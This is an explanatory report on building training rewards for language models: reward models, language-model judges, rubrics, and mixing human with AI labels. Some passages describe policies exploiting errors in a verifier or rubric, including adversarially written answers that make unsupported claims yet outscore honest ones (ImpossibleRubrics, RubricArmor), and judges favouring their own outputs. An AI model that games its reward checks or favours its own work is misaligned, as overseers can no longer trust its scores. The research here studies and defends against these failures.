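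Developers also have to decide how different the two answers should be. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, show that the information in a comparison depends partly on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater picks the first answer. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.19 for one that splits raters 75 to 25, and 0.05 for one that splits them 95 to 5. The answers should still differ in their features, or the choice reveals little. The researchers also found that comparing answers to different prompts made better use of a limited number of labels. Such comparisons also put the prompts' scores on a common scale.

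### Filtering, strength of preference and ties

Many developers remove pairs on which raters disagree, and some evidence supports this. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons produced worse reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference made a reward model perform worse on test data. Reversing the labels on those pairs improved the model, so many of them were probably mislabelled rather than just closely matched.

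But filtering also changes what the scores mean. Suppose three people judge each pair, and each has a 75% chance of choosing the cautious answer. All three choose it 42% of the time, and all three choose the other 1.6% of the time. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs gets odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the cautious answer, and the fitted gap grows from 1.1 to 3.3. If β stays the same, training pushes the policy towards the majority's choice three times as hard, even though the judges' opinions haven't changed. Recording only the majority's verdict raises the gap less, to about 1.7.

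Raters often say how much better one answer is than the other, but the basic loss ignores this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three common adjustments to the loss. The table applies the settings quoted in the paper to a pair of answers whose scores differ by 1.1, where raters called the preferred answer "significantly better".

| Method | Change to the loss | Resulting loss |
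|---|---|---|
| Basic Bradley-Terry | None | 0.29 |
| Margin | Subtracts 3 from the score difference | 2.04 |
| Scaling | Multiplies the loss by 3 | 0.86 |
| Soft label | Treats the label as 95% certain | 0.34 |

Training with a margin keeps widening the gap strongly until it is well above 3, while training with a soft label stops widening it at about 2.9, where the model's prediction is 95%. Meta used margins for its Llama 2 models, but according to Lambert it dropped them for Llama 3 after finding that they helped less at larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used scaling, citing earlier work in which scaling outperformed both the basic loss and margins.

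Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these settings by hand, without any model of how people use the grades. Their method learns from the data how large a gap corresponds to each grade. It matched or beat the older methods on several benchmarks, and predicted the strength of preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. An error of one grade can still mean confusing "slightly better" with "better".

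Their method also represents ties, as a band of small reward gaps around zero. Wang and colleagues instead discarded the HelpSteer3 pairs that raters had called about equal, roughly a tenth of that dataset. Discarding ties is simpler but can lose information. For example, if raters call a long and a short answer equally good, that is evidence against rewarding length.

When people rank several answers to one prompt, each answer appears in more than one of the resulting pairs. Nine ranked answers, for example, produce 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that scattering such pairs through the training data made the reward model overfit, so they put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

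### Strengths and weaknesses of a single score

The strongest argument for this design is that it takes little compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a reward model scores an answer in a single forward pass, processing the text once and writing nothing. A judge that writes a 300-token critique needs a further pass for nearly every token, which makes a large difference over a million answers. The reward model's scores are also based on tens of thousands of recorded human choices, and developers can check its predicted probabilities against choices they held back from training.

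However, a reward model gives a score without reasons. A reader can't tell from the number 4.66 that a superfluous clause raised it, and Liu and colleagues could show this only by writing different versions of the sentence. The model's standards are also fixed once training ends. A developer who later wants shorter answers has to collect new labels and retrain the model, or add a separate penalty for length.

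Reward models are also weak at judging unfamiliar outputs. Wang and colleagues excluded mathematics from this stage of training because they trusted programs more than the reward model to check it. In early experiments, including it had lowered results on a set of competition problems by 2%.

Even on general requests, their 72-billion-parameter reward model did not reliably reward following exact instructions. After training against it, one 8-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 72 to 90 on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality that a language model grades. Its score fell from 66% to 46% on IFEval, which uses programs to check exact instructions such as word limits. The researchers attribute this drop partly to the reward model favouring qualities that people generally like over strict compliance. They then added a stage of training that rewarded following instructions a program could check,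 and the finished model scored 84% on IFEval.

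## Using a language model as judge, with principles or rubrics

A general-purpose language model can also act as the evaluator, without being trained on thousands of comparisons. The developer writes down what a good answer looks like, gives the model an answer to assess and reads its verdict. Unlike a reward model, the judge can give reasons, and the developer can change its standards by editing the instructions. However, the reward depends on how the judge interprets those instructions.

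### Comparing two answers

In the simplest design, the developer writes a prompt that contains the user's request, two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction to say which is better. The judge writes a short comparison and ends with a letter in a fixed format so that a program can read it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt, with instructions to be impartial, consider as many factors as possible, and ignore the order and length of the answers.

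Developers can store these verdicts and train a reward model on them, so that the judge replaces the raters and the rest of the process stays the same. They can also call the judge while training the policy. Comparing every pair of answers then requires many judgments, because the 16 answers that a policy typically generates for one prompt form 120 pairs. Scoring each answer from 1 to 10 requires only 16 judgments.

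A judge model instructed only to give a score has to supply its own criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The trained model scored 23.9% on HealthBench when the judge saw only the prompt and the answer during training, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer.

### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

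Developers began writing down standards for a judge before rubrics became common. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote a short list of principles in plain English, such as preferring the less harmful answer (*Constitutional AI*, 2022).

In the first of two training stages, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge received both answers with one of the principles and chose between options A and B. Anthropic used the judge's probabilities for A and B as the label, so a label could be 80% for A rather than simply A. They combined these labels with human comparisons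 for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to both, and trained the policy against it. People contributed to the harmlessness training mainly through the list of principles.

Lee and colleagues at Google tested the substitution more directly in *RLAIF* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained one summarising model on a language model's preferences and another on human preferences. Human raters preferred the model trained on AI preferences to the untuned starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human preferences 73% of the time. When raters compared the two trained models with each other, each won about half the time. This is good evidence that the substitution works for summaries, where the judge is given the source text, but it doesn't show that the same judge could assess medical advice.

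General principles also leave much to the judge's interpretation. A judge told to prefer harmless answers must still decide whether a reply about chest pain has to list the symptoms that require an ambulance. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, produced a worse policy than training with criteria written for each prompt.

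### Training a judge to reason

Developers can also train the judge. In a common method, the judge reads two answers that people have already compared, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge when its choice matches the human preference. Researchers call the result a generative reward model.

The reasoning lets the judge check a calculation or compare an answer with the request point by point. But training of this kind rewards only the verdict. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, the judge can learn to prefer them too and write plausible reasons for its choice. On the difficult pairs in *RubricBench*, three generative reward models that reason before their verdict were right between 44.6% and 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Even a judge that does well on fixed pairs can train a worse policy than a less accurate judge does.

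### Marking a rubric

With a rubric, the developer decides in advance what to check for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. A language model, called the verifier, marks the criteria, and a program combines the marks. Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula:

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

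The formula counts negative weights without their minus signs. A rubric for the question about chest pain might contain three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Correct mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a heart problem cannot be ruled out from a description | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Lists symptoms that call for an ambulance | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −2 | Fault avoided | 2 |

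The answer earns 7 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. Suppose it includes "seek help if you get worse" and the verifier wrongly counts this as a list of symptoms. Its reward rises to 1.0, the maximum. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward for its prompt. If the policy wrote 16 answers that should all have scored 0.7, and the verifier made this mistake on one, the average would be about 0.72. Only the wrongly marked answer would be above it, so training would make that answer more likely and the other 15 less likely.

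Verifiers often mark answers wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five verifiers with the majority verdict of three stronger models on medical answers. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 92.6% of criteria, but the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%. In almost all of its errors, the small model gave credit that the majority refused. A verifier's accuracy can also vary by subject. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was about 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

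Expert-written rubrics in four well-known datasets average between 7 and 31 criteria, according to *Rubricon* (2026). If a verifier marks 92% of criteria correctly and its errors are independent, 71% of answers graded on 15 criteria will receive at least one wrong mark. Each mark matters less in a long rubric than in the example above, but a policy can still learn to exploit errors the verifier makes regularly.

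How the program combines the marks also affects what the policy learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a common alternative that subtracts the weight of any fault committed and divides by the weight of the desired criteria alone. The example answer would then score 5/8, or 0.625. A blank answer would score 0, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' formula would give it 0.2 for avoiding the fault.

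Under both formulas, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. With Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, an answer that never mentions the heart can still score 0.5 by listing emergency symptoms and avoiding a firm diagnosis. A developer can reduce this problem by grouping criteria and giving credit for a group only when an answer meets every criterion in it.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, they labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and calculated the reward using weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Training on the single score produced the better policy overall. The researchers say that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune, but make it easier to see how an answer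 earned its reward.

### What developers report using

Technical reports from 2025 describe a mixture of these designs. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 lists three kinds of reward: rules, a language model that scores answers against a reference answer, and, for prompts with no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade used a Bradley-Terry reward model for general requests.

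Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported that its Kimi K2 model judged its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs. The judge followed general rubrics, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that the company's data team had written for particular situations. DeepSeek reported that for V3.2 it used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt to score general tasks, and rules to score reasoning tasks.

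Anthropic still uses written principles. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers.

### Human-written and model-written rubrics

Model-written rubrics cost very little, so a developer can have one for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues released *RubricBench* in March 2026 to test how good such rubrics are. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each with a recorded human preference. Without seeing the answers, expert annotators wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria.

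The researchers had each judge choose between the answers with no rubric, then with a rubric it had written itself, and finally with the human-written one. For four of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of choices that matched the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
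| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points across all seven models, and by about 27 points for most of them. The absolute scores are low partly because the researchers chose difficult pairs. They looked for complicated requests, for pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident, and for cases in which other model judges had reasoned badly. A judge that scores 40% here could do much better on ordinary pairs. The gap between the two kinds of rubric is more informative because the pairs and the judge stay the same, though it might be smaller on easier pairs.

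To check whether the model judges were bad at applying rubrics, the team asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs. They matched the recorded preference 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, so Gemini's criteria themselves were misleading.

One request gives an amount of 120,000 and a period of 30 years and asks what the savings will be, but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks. Model-written rubrics also favoured the wrong answer on some safety requests. When an assistant should refuse a request, a model may list everything the request asks for as criteria, so a correct refusal fails the rubric. Judges were right on 25% to 39% of safety pairs with model-written rubrics, compared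 with about 90% with human-written ones.

Longer rubrics did not solve this. The five automatic methods examined in the paper recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched no human one. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since some may be reasonable points that the annotators left out. But combining 32 generated rubrics did not help, while Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria.

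Even with good rubrics, the judges were wrong at least about 15% of the time. One judge noted that an answer failed a requirement for complete, reusable code but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Calculating the result from separate marks for each criterion would prevent that mistake, but minor criteria could still outweigh an essential one.

### Using human preferences or reference answers

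A model can write much better criteria when it has some other source of human judgement. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one in each of about 36,600 comparisons from HelpSteer3. They then learned weights for these criteria, focusing on pairs that the current weights ranked wrongly or only narrowly right. For a new prompt, the system picks six of these criteria without using the answers.

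The same judge scored 59.0% on *RubricBench* with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human-written rubrics. Some of this improvement may come from learning the habits of particular raters, because *RubricBench* also takes pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the test, but they could not remove similarities in how the raters had judged. On safety, the learned criteria scored almost nine points lower than the human-written ones.

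A reference answer can help in a similar way. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with three kinds of rubric and tested them on 1,000 others. The policies scored 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians, 35.9% with rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics a model wrote without them. These differences are far smaller than in *RubricBench*, perhaps because the prompts were not chosen to be misleading. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training and also graded the main evaluations, so the policies may have gained some points by learning what it overrates.

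*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which several models draft a rubric independently and only the criteria that most of them include are kept. The method also checks that the reference answer meets every essential criterion. The vote should remove one model's odd ideas, but if every model overlooks the missing interest rate, the final rubric will omit it too.

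### Attacking and repairing generated rubrics

Training pushes a policy toward whatever earns a high reward, so a rubric also has to work on answers that its author did not expect. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence does not support the kind of answer requested, and an honest answer has to say so.

One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. A model-written rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of 0.0%, so an answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the problem scored 36.

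For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and evidence. A second model read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well, and a third scored this answer and a prepared honest one. A final model checked the designed answer against a list of claims that the evidence did and did not allow. Qin and colleagues called a rubric exploited if the designed answer made a claim the evidence did not allow and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

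Across 150 tasks, this happened to 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. Newer and larger models generally did better. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, even the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time. Telling that model to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate to 22%, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

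The rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model did the final check. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three different checking models gave exploitation rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The two more lenient models also flagged all 15 cases that the strictest one counted as exploits, so the defects are probably real even if their frequency is unclear. The attacking model could also read each rubric, whereas a policy normally receives only its rewards. But a policy gets many more attempts and can learn something about what the rubric accepts from each reward.

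In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of attack to improve rubrics before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a model-written rubric. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the changes. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

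In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics ranked the better answer first 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy rose only to 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out a complete bad answer. The rubrics hardly got longer, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

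Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with different rubrics. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. GPT-4.1 graded all of these policies, so the results show that the repaired rubrics brought the policies closer to GPT-4.1's standards, which people might not share. The repair process has the same weakness, because the judge that confirms the faults can make mistakes that end up in the rubric.

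### Order, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, once in each order. Lee and colleagues averaged the two results in *RLAIF*. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recorded a tie if the two runs chose different winners. Running both orders doubles the number of judgements, so comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 240. Marking each answer separately against a rubric avoids the problem because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

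Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for longer ones, because their lengths stay the same. Telling the judge to ignore length does not reliably work either. The prompt in *RubricBench* includes that instruction, but most judges without a rubric still did poorly on the benchmark's answer pairs, many of which have a longer or better-formatted wrong answer. Specific criteria help by directing the judge to the content, as long as they do not simply reward more of it.

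Researchers can also correct for length when they compare trained policies. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a policy trained with a competing method had a slightly higher win rate than the RubricArmor policy (40.0% to 39.6%). After a statistical correction for length, the RubricArmor policy had the higher win rate (33.6% to 31.9%).

Judges can also favour their own answers or those of related models. Pombal and colleagues measured this with formatting instructions and programming tests, because a program can check whether an output meets them. They counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. On the programming tests, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own outputs as with those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate of the twelve judges overall, with 97% of its marks correct, so high overall accuracy can hide a strong bias towards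 one source.

Self-preference bias varied between models, and some graded their own medical answers more strictly than other models'. On HealthBench, the bias changed a model's score by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. Criteria that describe faults were also more vulnerable. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored answers against a rubric.

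Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. They also suggest looking for criteria on which judges disagree, since self-preference is more likely there. In training, a developer can choose a judge from a different family than the policy, but models from different companies may have been trained on similar data or on one another's outputs. The risk is greatest when a policy judges its own outputs, because training can strengthen whatever the model already favours in its own writing.

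### From marking outputs to writing criteria

When a developer uses a rubric, people do most of their work before training starts. Writing rubrics for all the prompts in the medical run described earlier would take about 6,300 hours at half an hour per rubric, while judging every answer would take about 83,000 hours at five minutes per answer.

Developers often divide the work of writing rubrics between people and models. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test in which models edit PowerPoint files, a language model drafted the rubrics, then six experts revised them and checked one another's versions. This still took about 150 hours of human work. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), experts provide only general guidance, which a model uses to write a rubric for each financial question. These rubrics ranked answers much as expert-written ones did. On one of the three datasets, the expert rubrics listed many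 facts that the questions had not asked for, so expert rubrics can also reward padding.

People also have to check the verifier. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes human marks collected for this purpose, which took about 500 hours of skilled work. The researchers first removed about 6% of the criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two sets of marks on the rest agreed 90.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. This agreement is much closer than in most of the preference datasets discussed earlier, partly because the researchers had excluded criteria that depended on subjective preference.

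A person who writes criteria in advance has to predict what could go wrong, which someone reading the actual answer doesn't need to do. A physician would reject a reply that recommended ten times the safe dose of aspirin. A verifier that checks only the three criteria in the chest pain example could give the same reply full marks, because none of them covers dosage.

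## Choosing which outputs people should still judge

Physicians can catch errors like that overdose, but a developer can afford to show them only a small share of a model's answers. A language model can label answers cheaply, but its labels are often wrong. Human labels cost far more and are wrong less often if the labelers have enough knowledge and time. With a fixed budget, the developer has to decide which pairs of answers to send to people and how to use their labels to improve the millions of labels that people never check.

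### What the two kinds of label cost

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese internet company Tencent, reports the costs of both AI and human labels. Having GPT-3.5 compare nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32, while having three human annotators compare one pair of answers cost ¥6.3. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so the model cost less than ¥0.01 per pair and the people cost about 700 times as much. The paper also gives a cost of about ¥150 for human labels on a whole prompt, which is less than the ¥227 that 36 pairs would cost at ¥6.3 each. At ¥150, human labels would cost about 470 times as much as the model's.

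The cheap labels were poor. Human checkers agreed with the model's choices on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. After training on these labels, the policy won more often when human evaluators compared answers, but the share of its answers that they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to better style and worse accuracy. They then had the model check final answers against an answer key before comparing the reasoning. This raised label accuracy to 80% in mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, and raised the cost to only ¥0.35 per prompt. With these labels and some extra training pairs on harmful requests, satisfaction rose by 2.1 points, or about five answers in a test of only 240 prompts.

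GPT-3.5 and these prices are long out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from 2025, estimates that each human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes ten seconds to five minutes. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so a developer who pays everyone might spend more. For budgeting, the paper assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from language models that see human-labelled examples, and $0.01 for a bulk automatic check. On those assumptions, a human label costs 10 to 50 times as much as the automated options, and a specialist's label costs far more.

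Human labels are worth their higher price where they correct mistakes that a language model makes repeatedly. If human labels are $0.50 each and automatic ones are $0.01, $10,000 buys 20,000 human labels or a million automatic ones. The million would be the better purchase if the model's errors were random. When two outputs are close in quality, the information in a label is proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is the probability that the label is right. At 80% accuracy this is 0.36, so three such labels would be worth slightly more than one perfect label. But a language model tends to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of pairs, and buying more of its labels only repeats them.

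### How much relabelling can fix

Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs and gets 20% of them wrong, and the developer can pay people to relabel 7%. If the developer picks those 700 pairs at random, about 140 will have wrong labels, and correcting them leaves 1,860 errors, or 18.6%. If the developer could pick only wrong labels, people would correct 700 and leave 1,300, or 13%. A more realistic method might find pairs on which the model is wrong half the time, which would leave 16.5%.

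These figures assume that people are always right. If people mislabel 15% of the 700 pairs that the realistic method picks, 105 errors remain among those pairs, and the total error rate is 17.6%. Pairs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, and relabelling helps only where people are more accurate than the model.

No method of choosing pairs can get the share of wrong labels below 13% through relabelling alone. To do better, the developer has to use the human labels to retrain the model that labels the other 9,300 pairs. If the retrained model gets 12% of those wrong, the overall share falls to about 11.2%.

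### Finding likely errors with a reward model

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to look for mistakes in AI labels. GPT-4o first picks the better answer in each pair according to written criteria, and the team trains a reward model on these labels. They then sort the pairs by the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one.

A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in GPT-4o's other labels, and such labels are usually right. If the difference is close to zero or negative, the reward model could not fit the label even though it trained on it. For example, if GPT-4o nearly always prefers cautious answers about symptoms but once chose a reassuring one, that pair will end up near the bottom of the list. People relabel pairs from this part. At the very bottom, where labels contradict a strong pattern,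 the method reverses them without human review.

The team then trains a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs and the AI-labelled pairs nearest the top. It includes each human-labelled pair four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them, and leaves out a wide band of doubtful pairs in the middle. The new model sorts the pairs differently, people label another batch, and the cycle repeats.

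Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of randomly chosen human labels improved HH-RLHF accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The gain is far larger than relabelling alone could produce. Nobody relabelled the test pairs, so all of it came from what the reward model learned. The researchers also concentrated the human labels in a random quarter of the data. In HH-RLHF, people therefore labelled about 24% of the pairs in that quarter, roughly as many as GPT-4o had mislabelled there. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

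How human labels are used in the training data also matters. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% after five rounds. It reached 75.7% without any human labels, and 75.8% when human labels were included but not repeated and doubtful pairs were kept.

However, the study collected no new human labels. When the method selected an example for human labelling, the researchers used a label from the existing dataset. They had already altered these labels by training a reward model on all the original human choices, then reversing the labels that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. The resulting labels all matched a single reward model, so they were much easier for another reward model to learn than real human choices would be. Real raters would probably need to label more than 6% to reach the same accuracy,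 and might never reach it.

The team also trained small policies on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each policy's answers above the starting model's.

| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
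| All human labels, after the reversals | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The targeted labels beat the full human set on both datasets. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method leaves out noisy pairs. The advantage is just over two points on 4,000 test prompts, only a little more than chance could produce, and the judge was a language model.

### Using human labels to guide model judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applied a similar idea to 40 million public preference pairs, this time with real annotators. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week between them for about nine months, which implies a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. The paper gives only an upper bound of 500,000.

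In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. They then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those the model had difficulty with. They retrieved up to eight for each pair it got wrong. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, for example two at a probability of 75% and one at 95%.

Several language models then labelled the new pairs. Their prompt included up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled, so that the models could follow the human decisions. The team combined the models' labels by voting.

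To check the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team trained a second reward model only on human-verified labels. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. The final training set had 26 million pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the process had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

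To measure the effect of the human labels, the researchers repeated the eight rounds without them. The reward model trained with human guidance averaged 79.0% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.2% without it and 72.2% with the original labels left unfiltered. Adding back rejected pairs with their labels reversed widened the gap, to 83.0% with human guidance and 74.5% without. Part of the difference comes directly from the human-labelled pairs, which were also in the training data. But people had judged only a minority of the pairs, so the result is still good evidence that their labels improved the rest. The evidence is also stronger than RLTHF's, because the annotators made new judgements.

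The annotators produced more useful labels when they had help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Adding a model's notes on what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points. When the annotators could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code, the gain was 3.2 points, and they were still responsible for the final decisions. A developer who spends the whole budget on quick, unaided judgements may therefore see little improvement.

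### Choosing the most informative comparisons

Active learning assumes there are no AI labels and looks for the comparisons that would teach a reward model most. A pair of evenly matched outputs provides more information than a lopsided pair, but a set of evenly matched pairs can still be wasteful if they all test the same thing.

Shen and colleagues, in *Reviving The Classics*, account for both by using a standard measure from statistics called Fisher information. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features by weights. Let d be the difference between the two answers' feature lists, and p the predicted probability that a rater picks the first. The information in a set of comparisons is

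I = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is a matrix containing the product of every two entries of d. The method picks the set for which this matrix has the largest determinant, which statisticians call a D-optimal design. A larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the weights.

Suppose there are only two features, length and accuracy. Two evenly matched pairs that each differ by one unit of length, and not at all in accuracy, give

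I = 0.25 × [1 0; 0 0] + 0.25 × [1 0; 0 0] = [0.5 0; 0 0]

The determinant is zero because these comparisons provide no information about how much raters value accuracy. If the second pair differs by one unit of accuracy instead, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Even if the model is already 95% sure of the rater's choice in that pair, the determinant is about 0.012, so the accuracy comparison is still more informative than a second comparison about length. A rule that picked the pairs where the model was least sure of the rater's choice would have chosen the second length comparison.

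Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting which pairs of answers to label, on two datasets, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them to label. Two versions of the D-optimal rule generally needed the fewest labels to reach a given quality, and their results varied less from run to run. Using smaller batches and retraining more often improved results further.

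The researchers treated another reward model's labels as the truth, so the experiment measured how quickly one model could learn to copy another. People are harder to copy, especially on close comparisons, where the Prolific participants often changed their choice when asked again. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is based on the idea that these near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. The Skywork team instead prioritized objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs that the annotators could not decide.

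A reward model can be unsure about a pair of outputs because it has not yet learned something or because people disagree about which output is better. A human label teaches the model something new in the first case, but further labels mostly confirm the disagreement in the second. The probability p is close to 50% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which pairs are worth paying people to label. Asking several people about a small sample of uncertain pairs would help to separate the two cases.

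### Predicting the best mix of labels

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HyPER, a system that predicts how good a reward model each mix of human and AI labels would produce, rather than searching for individual errors. For HyPER, the team built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of outputs that both Prolific crowd workers and GPT-4 had labelled. They could then create any mix by choosing either the human or the GPT-4 label for each pair.

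Miranda (2024) explains the steps in a blog post also called *Hybrid preferences*. The researchers trained reward models on different mixes and recorded their scores on RewardBench. For each mix, they counted how many of the pairs sent to people had certain characteristics, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from these counts. This let them evaluate many other mixes without training a reward model for each, and they chose the one with the highest predicted score.

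The formula is quadratic, so the benefit of sending more pairs of one kind to people can shrink and eventually become negative. With a single characteristic, it would be

predicted score = a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of such pairs that people label. If b and c are positive, the best number is b/2c. A straight-line formula could only ever recommend sending people all the pairs of a given kind or none of them.

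On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human set. Overall, the chosen mixes scored 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than human or AI labels alone, and 2% to 3% better in best-of-n tests on other benchmarks. The method also worked on datasets the predictor had not seen, including HelpSteer2.

The study used real human labels but measured success on a benchmark, RewardBench. If a model trained on a mix of labels scores higher than one trained on the fully human set, it agrees more often with the answers marked as preferred in RewardBench, which may differ from those the people who labelled MultiPref would prefer. The method also needs a large set of pairs with both kinds of label before it can predict anything, so a developer saves money only by reusing the predictor on later datasets.

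### Where human judgement adds most

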